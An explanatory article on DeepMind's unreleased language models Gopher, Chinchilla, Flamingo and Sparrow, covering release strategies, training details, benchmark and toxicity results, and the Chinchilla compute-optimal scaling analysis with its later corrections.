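# DeepMind's unreleased models of 2021 and 2022: Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow

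## What does it mean to announce a model without releasing it?

Between December 2021 and September 2022 DeepMind, a London research company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, presented four artificial intelligence systems: Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow. It announced them without releasing them, meaning that it published a detailed paper on each but gave the public no copy of the system and no way to use it. Gopher and Chinchilla are large language models, and Flamingo and Sparrow each build on one.

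### Large language models

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Gopher's vocabulary had 32,000 of them, and a token covered about four characters of ordinary English on average. As Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, explain, the usual approach breaks the probability of a whole text into a chain of smaller predictions:

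P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A system that can compute these factors can also write, by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. Many tasks can be framed as continuing a text. For example, a user can get a translation by typing a few sentences with their translations, then a new sentence, and letting the model continue. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and it requires no further training.

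The probabilities come from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, or weights. During training, the network predicts each next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares this approximation with a fuller count. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out the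 corrections takes about four more operations. For Gopher the formula gives about 5.0 × 10²³ operations, while DeepMind's detailed counts came to 5.76 × 10²³ and later 6.3 × 10²³. At this scale a developer can typically afford to train a model only once.

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and arguments about release are mostly about who should have that file. Gopher's parameters, at two bytes each, would fill about 560 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Running the model is harder, because each processor core that DeepMind used had 16 gigabytes of memory, and the weights alone would fill the memory of more than thirty cores. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it for another purpose and pass it on, without paying for the original training.

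### The choices open to a developer in 2021

AI researchers were expected to share their models. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes how researchers routinely write a paper for a conference and put the code, often with the trained model, on a public website. Shevlane gives a scientific reason for this, which is that a paper reports how a model performed, but the model itself is the best description, and other scientists need it to check the claims. Sharing also spreads working software around the world as a by-product of publication, before anyone has treated it as a possible hazard.

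OpenAI departed from this norm on 14 February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the weights would at first limit how many organisations could offer such a model and give the field time to discuss what to do.

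By May 2019 OpenAI had moved from withholding its larger GPT-2 models to a staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models in order of size and watches what happens after each step. That month it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), a report on OpenAI's work, describes the intervals between releases as time for analysing risks and benefits. OpenAI also recorded that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, and that the makers of Grover, a comparable system, had kept their largest versions private.

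OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after nine months, by which time it had some evidence about the risks. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the largest model seemed to add little risk. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak support for staged release as a safeguard, because few people may have wanted to misuse a model of that quality, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

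OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on its own computers. From 11 June 2020 it offered access through an application programming interface (API), which let a customer's program send text over the internet and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for preferring this to open-sourcing the model. The first was commercial, as the income would help pay for its research. The others were that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model themselves and that OpenAI could respond to misuse. It reviewed applications before they went live and cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam. It could not have withdrawn access in this way from someone who had downloaded the weights.

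Other developers continued to release their models. In 2021 EleutherAI, a decentralised collective of researchers, published the language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J for anyone to download, along with the dataset used to train them. The models were far smaller than GPT-3.

A developer could also say nothing about a model. DeepMind did this with Gopher for about a year. Its documentation dates the model to December 2020, and *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced it publicly on 8 December 2021. DeepMind then took the remaining option, which was to publish a paper without releasing the model.

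### Where Gopher falls on Solaiman's scale

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged such choices in six levels, according to how a developer first released a system:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can reach the system or its components. Her examples are Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen.
- Gradual or staged release: the developer widens access over time, as with GPT-2.
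- Hosted access: the developer runs the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a simple interface. Midjourney, an image generator, worked this way.
- Cloud-based or API access: outsiders can connect their own programs to the model, as with GPT-3.
- Downloadable: outsiders can obtain the weights, though some other component, such as the training data, may stay private. Meta's OPT-175B of 2022 is an example.
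- Fully open: everything is available, including the training data, as with GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

With each step down the list, outsiders can audit and study a system more fully, and the developer loses control over its use. When a model is fully closed, only the developer can study it, which also concentrates influence in the few companies able to build one. The levels in between give the developer some control and outsiders some access. An API lets a company monitor its users and limit how much they generate, but outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running standard tests through OpenAI's API.

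Gopher belongs at the closed end of Solaiman's scale if only access to the model counts. But she defines a fully closed system as one whose components are all out of reach, and she includes a technical paper on how a developer trained a model among the components that help others replicate it. DeepMind published such a paper, more than a hundred pages long, in December 2021. Her lowest level therefore covers both models whose existence is secret and models that a well-funded rival could start copying from a published description. Gopher moved from the first group to the second when the paper came out, but stayed at the same level.

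DeepMind was one of many developers that kept models closed. In Solaiman's survey of systems from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for more of the closed systems than any other developers. Solaiman acknowledges that powerful models may need more deliberation and stronger safeguards, but she also points to the number of large companies that could afford to build a language model and keep it closed.

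### DeepMind before Gopher

Before Gopher, DeepMind was best known for AlphaGo, which defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, a report for Fortune magazine, noted that the company had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft or its own sister company Google. The gap was partly due to how little DeepMind had publicized. Going by the date in its documentation, Gopher existed about six months after OpenAI opened its API, but the public heard of it only a year after that. DeepMind also told Kahn that it had no plans to sell Gopher, so OpenAI's first reason for offering an API hardly applied.

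AlphaFold shows that DeepMind had no general rule against release, so keeping Gopher private was a decision about that kind of model. In July 2021, five months before it announced Gopher, the company published AlphaFold's code and made the trained parameters available, at first for non-commercial use only. That month it also posted *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale*, on predicting structures for an organism's whole set of proteins. It and the European Bioinformatics Institute also opened a free database of predicted structures for nearly all human proteins, which let biologists look up a structure without running the program themselves. The comparison with Gopher has limits, because a program that predicts protein shapes can be abused in fewer ways than one that writes fluent text on any subject.

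DeepMind also announced Chinchilla, Flamingo and Sparrow without releasing them. Chinchilla was a smaller language model than Gopher, trained on more text. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built Flamingo by connecting Chinchilla to a system for processing images, so that it could answer questions about pictures and video. Sparrow was a dialogue agent, a version of Chinchilla trained further on human judgements of its replies. DeepMind recorded the decisions not to release Gopher and Chinchilla in their model cards, which are standard tables describing a model, its intended users and its known risks.

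| System | Announced | Size | What DeepMind published | What DeepMind withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion parameters; 300 billion training tokens | Architecture, training settings, make-up of the dataset, results on 152 tasks, model card | Weights, any means of use, the dataset and the software that prepared it |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion parameters; 1.4 trillion training tokens | Method for choosing model size and amount of data, test results, model card | Weights, any means of use, the dataset (the same collection as Gopher's) |
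| Flamingo | April 2022 | 80 billion parameters, including Chinchilla's 70 billion | Architecture, description of the training data, results on 16 benchmarks | Weights, any means of use, the datasets that DeepMind collected for it |
| Sparrow | September 2022 | 70 billion parameters | Training method, the rules for the agent's behaviour, test results | Weights, any means of use |

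## What was Gopher, and what did DeepMind tell the public about it?

Gopher was the largest of six language models that DeepMind trained to study how a model's abilities change with its size. It had 280 billion parameters, and the others had 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion. Rae and colleagues trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text, so they could attribute differences in performance mainly to size. But because Gopher is about forty times as big as the next largest model, the results do not show how large a model must be to acquire an ability that appears only in Gopher.

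### How DeepMind built it

All six models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (16,384 in Gopher) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a second step processes each list separately. After 80 layers, Gopher turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, it processed 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time.

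Gopher's size can be calculated from the dimensions that DeepMind published. Each layer has about 13 × 16,384² parameters, with 5 × 16,384² in attention and 8 × 16,384² in the feed-forward step. The 80 layers together have about 279 billion parameters, and the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers adds another half a billion.

Training took 920 hours in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's specialised chips at a data centre in the US state of Georgia. Rae and colleagues estimated the emissions at 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 552 tonnes for GPT-3.

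They also reported a mistake. To save memory, they had stored each parameter in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Many training updates were too small to change a number stored so coarsely, so many parameters stayed the same for long stretches. In later tests on the 417-million-parameter model, the team found that keeping a more precise copy of the parameters for the updates solved the problem, and it recommended this to other groups. In its later work on Chinchilla, DeepMind identified a more basic flaw, that Gopher was too large for its training compute.

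### The training data

In 2020, DeepMind assembled a collection of text called MassiveText. It holds 2.35 billion documents, or about 10.5 terabytes, and 99% of the text is English. DeepMind trained Gopher on only about an eighth of it. The researchers tried seven mixtures of the main sources and chose one that worked well on several tests, so each source's share of the training data differs from its share of the collection.

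| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages that DeepMind collected) | 506 billion | 48% |
| Books | 560 billion | 27% |
| News | 676 billion | 10% |
| C4 (an existing collection of web pages) | 182 billion | 10% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 422 billion | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% |

At these rates, Gopher read Wikipedia about one and a half times but saw only about 2% of the available code.

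DeepMind put much of the work into discarding bad web pages. It removed any page that had fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or that contained fewer than two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with". It also removed near-duplicates. If more than 80% of the distinct 13-word sequences in a pair of documents appeared in both, it deleted one of the two at random. Rae and colleagues checked these steps by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on small samples from each stage, and found that both the filters and the removal of duplicates improved the results considerably.

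DeepMind filtered out sexually explicit pages but kept racist, sexist and otherwise abusive text. It did this partly because a model needs to have seen abuse to recognise it, and partly because automatic filters tend to delete harmless writing by or about minority groups. The team also chose not to train a program to select pages resembling Wikipedia, because this could have removed whole dialects.

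### Test results

Rae and colleagues tested the six models on 152 tasks. Most were multiple-choice, and the researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Scores from earlier language models were available for 124 of the tasks, and Gopher beat the best of these on 100, or 81%. This count does not distinguish narrow wins from large ones. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from size, because the earlier models were trained on different data.

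Gopher's largest gains over earlier language models were in reading and factual knowledge. It scored 71.6% on a set of high-school reading comprehension questions, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier language model. People hired online to answer the same questions scored 69.4%, but careful readers could reach 94.2%. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically for the test scored 90.5%. On a fact-checking test that required labeling claims as supported or refuted, Gopher scored 77.5%, while the previous best language model scored 67.0%.

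Gopher averaged 60.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and the test's creators estimated that human experts would score 89.8%.

Gopher improved on the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on 79 tasks, by less than that on 57, and not at all on 16. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6% on the high-school reading test, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so scores on this test improved greatly somewhere between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. But on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, Gopher did worse than some of the smaller models. Rae and colleagues concluded in 2021 that size alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. In fact-checking, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from claims that the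 evidence could not settle. The researchers took this to mean that greater size added factual knowledge but not a deeper understanding of misinformation.

All these scores come from DeepMind's own tests. The team removed training documents that closely resembled some of the test questions, but warned that others might have remained, especially for tests published after Gopher was trained. Outsiders had neither the model nor the data, so they could not check how much any remaining overlap affected the scores.

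### Toxic language and confident errors

Rae and colleagues studied abusive language by having each model continue about 10,000 sentence openings from the web, 25 times each. They scored the results with Perspective, an automatic classifier that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. More toxic openings led to more toxic continuations, and this effect was stronger in larger models, levelling off at around 7 billion parameters. When the models wrote without an opening, toxicity was low and did not rise with model size.

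Larger models were also better at recognising abuse. After seeing 20 labelled comments, Gopher could rank a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76% of the time, while the smaller models did little better than chance. Classifiers built for the purpose did much better than Gopher, whose mistakes were also uneven. For example, it too often labelled text about Muslims as toxic.

All six models predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English, and the gap did not close as the models grew. The team found no consistent link between size and gender stereotypes, but its measurements were fragile. Changing "was" to "is" in the test sentence "The nurse was a ..." could alter the trend.

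Gopher was not built for conversation. When a user typed "What am I thinking?", it produced text resembling a blog post. DeepMind turned it into a chatbot, Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, by placing a sample conversation and a description of a polite, knowledgeable assistant before the user's words. In one conversation, the chatbot discussed cell biology and supplied a working Wikipedia link, but it also wrongly implied that all single-celled organisms are prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus).

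In another conversation, Gopher named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open, which Emma Raducanu won. DeepMind had collected the training text in 2020, so Gopher could not have learned the result, but it gave the previous year's champion instead of replying that it did not know. It also gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 instead of 0. When asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers, it replied that it was not.

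### What DeepMind disclosed about access

DeepMind stated its decision not to release Gopher in the model card, in an appendix that begins on page 49 of the paper. The card's entry on intended users reads, "DeepMind researchers. We will not make this model available publicly." The card gives no reason for the decision and no condition under which DeepMind might reconsider it. It warns against building any application on Gopher without further work on safety and fairness.

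Rae and colleagues also included a datasheet, a similar document for datasets, in which DeepMind said it would not distribute MassiveText or the software that prepared it. The paper describes the filters in enough detail for another developer to write similar software, but the collection would be harder to rebuild. Books supplied more than a quarter of the training text, and the datasheet gives their range of dates, 1500 to 2008, but no titles or supplier. DeepMind also said there that it had done no ethical review of the data collection.

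In the announcement on DeepMind's website, Rae and colleagues promised to be open about the limitations of the company's models, and they reproduced the conversation about the US Open as an example of what Gopher got wrong. The announcement did not mention access, so readers had to consult the appendix to learn that nobody outside DeepMind would be able to use the model.

The model card flatly ruled out public access, but DeepMind was less definite about its commercial plans. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its vice president of research, told Kahn, "That's not the focus right now," which left room for a product later.

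The year between training and announcement also kept outsiders from knowing how far AI had advanced. In September 2021, forecasters competing for prizes predicted that the best score on MMLU would reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher, which scored 60.0%, had already existed for about nine months and could probably have beaten the 2022 forecast that day. Governments and anyone else who judged the field by its publications would have been similarly behind. DeepMind did not explain the delay when it announced Gopher, though testing six models on 152 tasks must have taken some of the time.

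### The argument for fixing harms after training

The paper's discussion of safety leaves more room for release than the model card does. Rae and colleagues thought developers could address some harms, such as leaks of private information and poor performance in certain languages, during the original training. They believed many others were better handled afterwards, through further training, monitoring, consultation with the people affected, and "controlled or staged release strategies".

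They gave several reasons. Developers rarely retrain a large model because retraining is expensive, so an error from the original training lasts a long time, while they can correct later adjustments quickly. What counts as safe also depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation program may need to reproduce it to be accurate. A developer may also use the same model to write replies and to screen them for abuse. Removing toxic text from the original training data could make the model worse at screening, because it would have fewer examples of abuse to learn from.

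Some of the paper's results support this. Across the six models, the ability to produce toxic text grew along with the ability to recognise it, as one would expect from the point about screening. The chatbot prompt is an example of a quick correction, since it stopped larger models from giving more toxic replies than smaller ones without any retraining.

Other results are less encouraging. When DeepMind researchers used Gopher to write questions designed to provoke the chatbot, it insulted the user and repeated discriminatory jokes despite its prompt. DeepMind also trained Gopher further on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and asked people to compare its replies with those of the prompted version. In 1,400 ratings, they preferred each version about half the time. The experiment measured preference, not safety, but it shows that further training does not automatically improve a model. Rae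 and colleagues acknowledged that their argument depended on such evidence. If later corrections do not work, the faults remain until the developer trains a new model.

The argument also depends on someone responsible controlling the model after training. If DeepMind had published Gopher's weights, it could not have monitored users as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and users could have left out the polite prompt or trained the model to be more abusive. A developer that plans to fix harms later therefore has a reason to withhold the weights, at least until the safeguards work without its supervision.

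It is a weaker reason for refusing all outside use. If safety depends on the application, a developer needs to see people using the model in particular applications, and DeepMind could have done this with a small group of approved users. DeepMind could justify waiting by saying that its own researchers had already found more problems than they knew how to fix. Waiting would be consistent with the card's warning about applications, but it does not explain why the card ruled out public access altogether. Rae and colleagues accepted some responsibility for safeguards wherever Gopher "is deployed", so they seem to have considered its use beyond research.

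### The companion paper on risks

On the same day, DeepMind published two other papers on language models. One described RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a large database as it writes. This reduces the cost of training and makes it easier to trace the sources of an answer. The other, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), identified 21 risks and grouped them into six areas.

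| Area | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | A model works less well for some social groups |
| Information hazards | 3 | A model reveals private data |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | A user follows false medical advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Criminals produce personalised scams cheaply |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Users trust a chatbot too much because it seems human |
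| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Automation reduces the quality of some jobs |

Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk as observed or anticipated, and they labelled leaks of private data as observed. A language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them, even when the user is not trying to extract anything. ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers in this way. Other researchers estimated that at least 0.1% of GPT-2's output samples contained text copied word for word from its training data. Larger models memorise more, which made the risk relevant to Gopher. DeepMind acknowledged in Gopher's model card that the training data probably included personal information.

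A model might also correctly infer private facts that it had never seen. It could infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from the way they write, using patterns learned from other people's text. The survey classed this as an anticipated risk. The person affected might not notice any difference between a leak and a correct inference. Removing personal details from the training data helps to prevent leaks, but a model could still make inferences about people whose details were never in the data. Preventing that may require limits on what the model can do in particular applications.

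Poor performance for some groups can also be hard to detect because people who find that a system does not understand their dialect often change how they speak to it. The developer then sees fewer failures and may conclude that the system works well for everyone. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers ask users how they adjust their language to get a useful answer, rather than whether they can get one.

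In the survey, Weidinger and colleagues listed limits on who can use a model, and for what, among the ways to reduce harm. But in their sixth area, they noted that many people cannot access language models and may miss out on the benefits. Keeping Gopher private made it harder for criminals to misuse the model, but it also contributed to this inequality.

The survey's stated aims were to help organisations make responsible decisions about language models, to inform public discussion, and to guide research on reducing the risks. In the announcement, Rae and colleagues added that focusing on one risk could make others worse. For example, filters that remove toxic language can make a model less useful to the minority groups whose writing they wrongly flag.

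Some linguists and AI researchers were calling on companies to stop building such models, and Kahn also wrote that DeepMind had tried to "inoculate itself" against this criticism by publishing the survey alongside Gopher. The dates suggest that this was not the only motive. Weidinger and colleagues began the survey in autumn 2020, at about the time DeepMind was training Gopher, and finished in summer 2021. DeepMind had the survey ready months before the announcement and chose to publish the two together.

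The survey was not enough to decide whether DeepMind should release Gopher, because that decision required weighing risks against benefits, and Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of language models. They also excluded harms that would require much more advanced systems. Much of their evidence on stereotypes, toxic language and leaked data came from GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's BERT, all of which people outside the companies that built them had been able to test.

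## What did Chinchilla show, and why did DeepMind publish the method?

Chinchilla showed that Gopher was about four times too large for the compute DeepMind had spent on it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The two models took roughly the same compute to train, yet Chinchilla did better on almost every test. DeepMind published the result and its method for choosing a model's size in March 2022, after its internal ethics board had debated whether publishing would be unethical.

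### How to divide a fixed amount of compute

A developer usually knows in advance how many chips it can use and for how long, which fixes the training compute C. Because C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. A very small model soon stops improving however much text it is trained on, while a very large one uses up the compute before it has been trained on much. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss, which they called compute-optimal.

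Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. No model can reach that, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had studied the same question in 2020 and concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much training data. Developers mostly put their extra compute into larger models. GPT-3, Gopher and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

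### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split a compute budget between model size and training data.

One estimate came from training curves, which track a model's loss as training proceeds. The team trained each size of model four times, each for a different length of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and the number of training tokens. They then fitted a simple law to these results to estimate how the best model size grows with compute.

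For another estimate, the team fixed nine levels of compute and trained models of many sizes at each one, adjusting the number of tokens to keep compute constant. At each level, loss plotted against model size forms a valley. Models on the left are too small, and models on the right are so large that the fixed compute trains them on too few tokens. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then worked out how that point moves as compute grows.

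The remaining estimate came from fitting one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to its limited training. The team fitted the five constants to the measured losses and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

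The best split follows from the formula. Suppose a developer increases N by 1% and reduces D by 1%, which leaves the compute almost unchanged. The size term falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND makes the best model size proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens proportional to C^b, where b = α/(α + β). The other methods also produce a pair of exponents, so the results are easy to compare.

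| Method | a (parameters) | b (tokens) | Advice for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Curves of equal compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the tokens |

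All three of DeepMind's estimates imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For Gopher's compute, the training curves gave an optimal size of 67 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, while the fitted formula gave 40 billion parameters. Researchers have since summarised the result as a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

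Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the changes are small by the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and used losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of a planned 130 billion still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the developer had planned to stop there. Short runs therefore looked less effective than they were. Small compute budgets seemed to need more data than they did, so the amount of data needed appeared to grow only slowly with compute. Kaplan's team had also used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

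DeepMind compared the two recommendations at 10²¹ operations. Kaplan's law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training curves gave 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The team also repeated the equal-compute method on two other collections of text. The exponent for parameters was 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on computer code, so the result did not depend on the mixture in MassiveText.

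### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

Putting both models into the fitted formula, with the constants printed in the paper, shows where the improvement comes from.

| Part of the loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total, from unrounded terms | 1.993 | 1.937 |

The data term falls by 0.088, while the size term rises by only 0.031. Gopher already had so many parameters that its limited size accounted for little of its loss, and most of the possible improvement would have come from training it on more data.

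Chinchilla's total is about 0.057 lower than Gopher's. Under the formula, no model can get below 1.69, and the difference is almost a fifth of the gap between Gopher's total and that limit. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from about 13.6% to 14.4%.

By the 6ND approximation, training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ operations, about a sixth more than Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. But if DeepMind had used the extra compute to train Gopher on more text, the formula predicts that its loss would have fallen by only about 0.01. Most of the predicted gain comes from dividing the compute differently between model size and text.

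### The test at full scale

The equal-compute runs used at most about a two-hundredth of Gopher's compute, so the recommendation for a model trained with as much compute as Gopher was a long extrapolation. To test it, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, the top of the range its estimates suggested. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but represents each token with 8,192 numbers instead of 16,384, which cuts the number of parameters to a quarter.

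| Test (results published in March 2022) | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied language tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| High-school reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| PIQA, common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Its average already exceeded the forecasters' prediction for June 2023. It was still weak at mathematics, scoring 31.9% on the high-school questions, where guessing would give 25%. On most shared tests, it also outperformed GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, although the latter had more than seven times as many parameters.

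A better model could also have produced more toxic text, since it imitates its training text more closely. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them with the same classifier they used for Gopher's. The average toxicity was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, a difference they considered negligible. They also tested how well the models identified which person a pronoun referred to. Chinchilla was more accurate than Gopher by 8.3 percentage points for female pronouns but only 3.2 for male ones.

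Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from changes other than its size and the amount of data. DeepMind had switched to an improved training algorithm and corrected the mistake in storing parameters that had held Gopher back. In a comparison at 680 million parameters, the new set-up clearly outperformed the old one. The researchers did not retrain Gopher with these changes, so their exact contribution is unknown. They also warned that Chinchilla was trained on more text, which might have included more of the test material, so they gave less weight to its results in predicting standard collections of text than to its results on MMLU and BIG-bench.

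Hoffmann and colleagues compared only two models at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and ran no tests at scales between these and their much smaller experiments. They also found that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a simple power law would predict, so they thought even the sizes they recommended might be too large.

The result made the supply of text much more important. According to the training curves, a model of Gopher's size would need 5.9 trillion tokens and 17 times Gopher's compute to be compute-optimal, and a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens. MassiveText held about 2.35 trillion. Chinchilla's training included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and more than one pass through parts of DeepMind's web collection, although the team had designed its analysis for training without repeated text. The team also pointed out that larger collections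 would contain more private information and abusive language.

Two weeks later, DeepMind published a summary on its website, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*. In it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) applied the method to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had just announced. PaLM outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks but took about five times as much compute to train. They calculated that training a 140-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of that compute.

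### Later checks

The fitted formula contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper that shows each training run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gives the model's size and compute, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01. They extracted 245 runs, left out five with unusually high losses, and refitted the formula. Their constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

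They found two causes for the difference. First, DeepMind had rounded β to 0.28, though a comment in the paper's source file gave 0.2849. D is so large that this rounding changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that they met the program's stopping condition too early. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed this.

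The early stop also explained why DeepMind's range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

The correction strengthened the main result. DeepMind's original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at this scale, which contradicts its other two estimates and the 20 it used for Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20, with an exponent of 0.51 for parameters. In the worked example, Gopher's loss becomes 2.000 and Chinchilla's 1.974, so the predicted gain is less than half as large as before. Chinchilla's size and data terms are now almost equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, as they should be near the best split.

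Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked a different input, the number of parameters in each experimental model. For all 50 models, the sizes DeepMind listed differed from those given by a standard formula, by up to 15.2%. They repeated the analysis with the listed sizes, the standard ones and a third set from a formula that matched most of DeepMind's figures. The best ratio stayed close to 20 each time.

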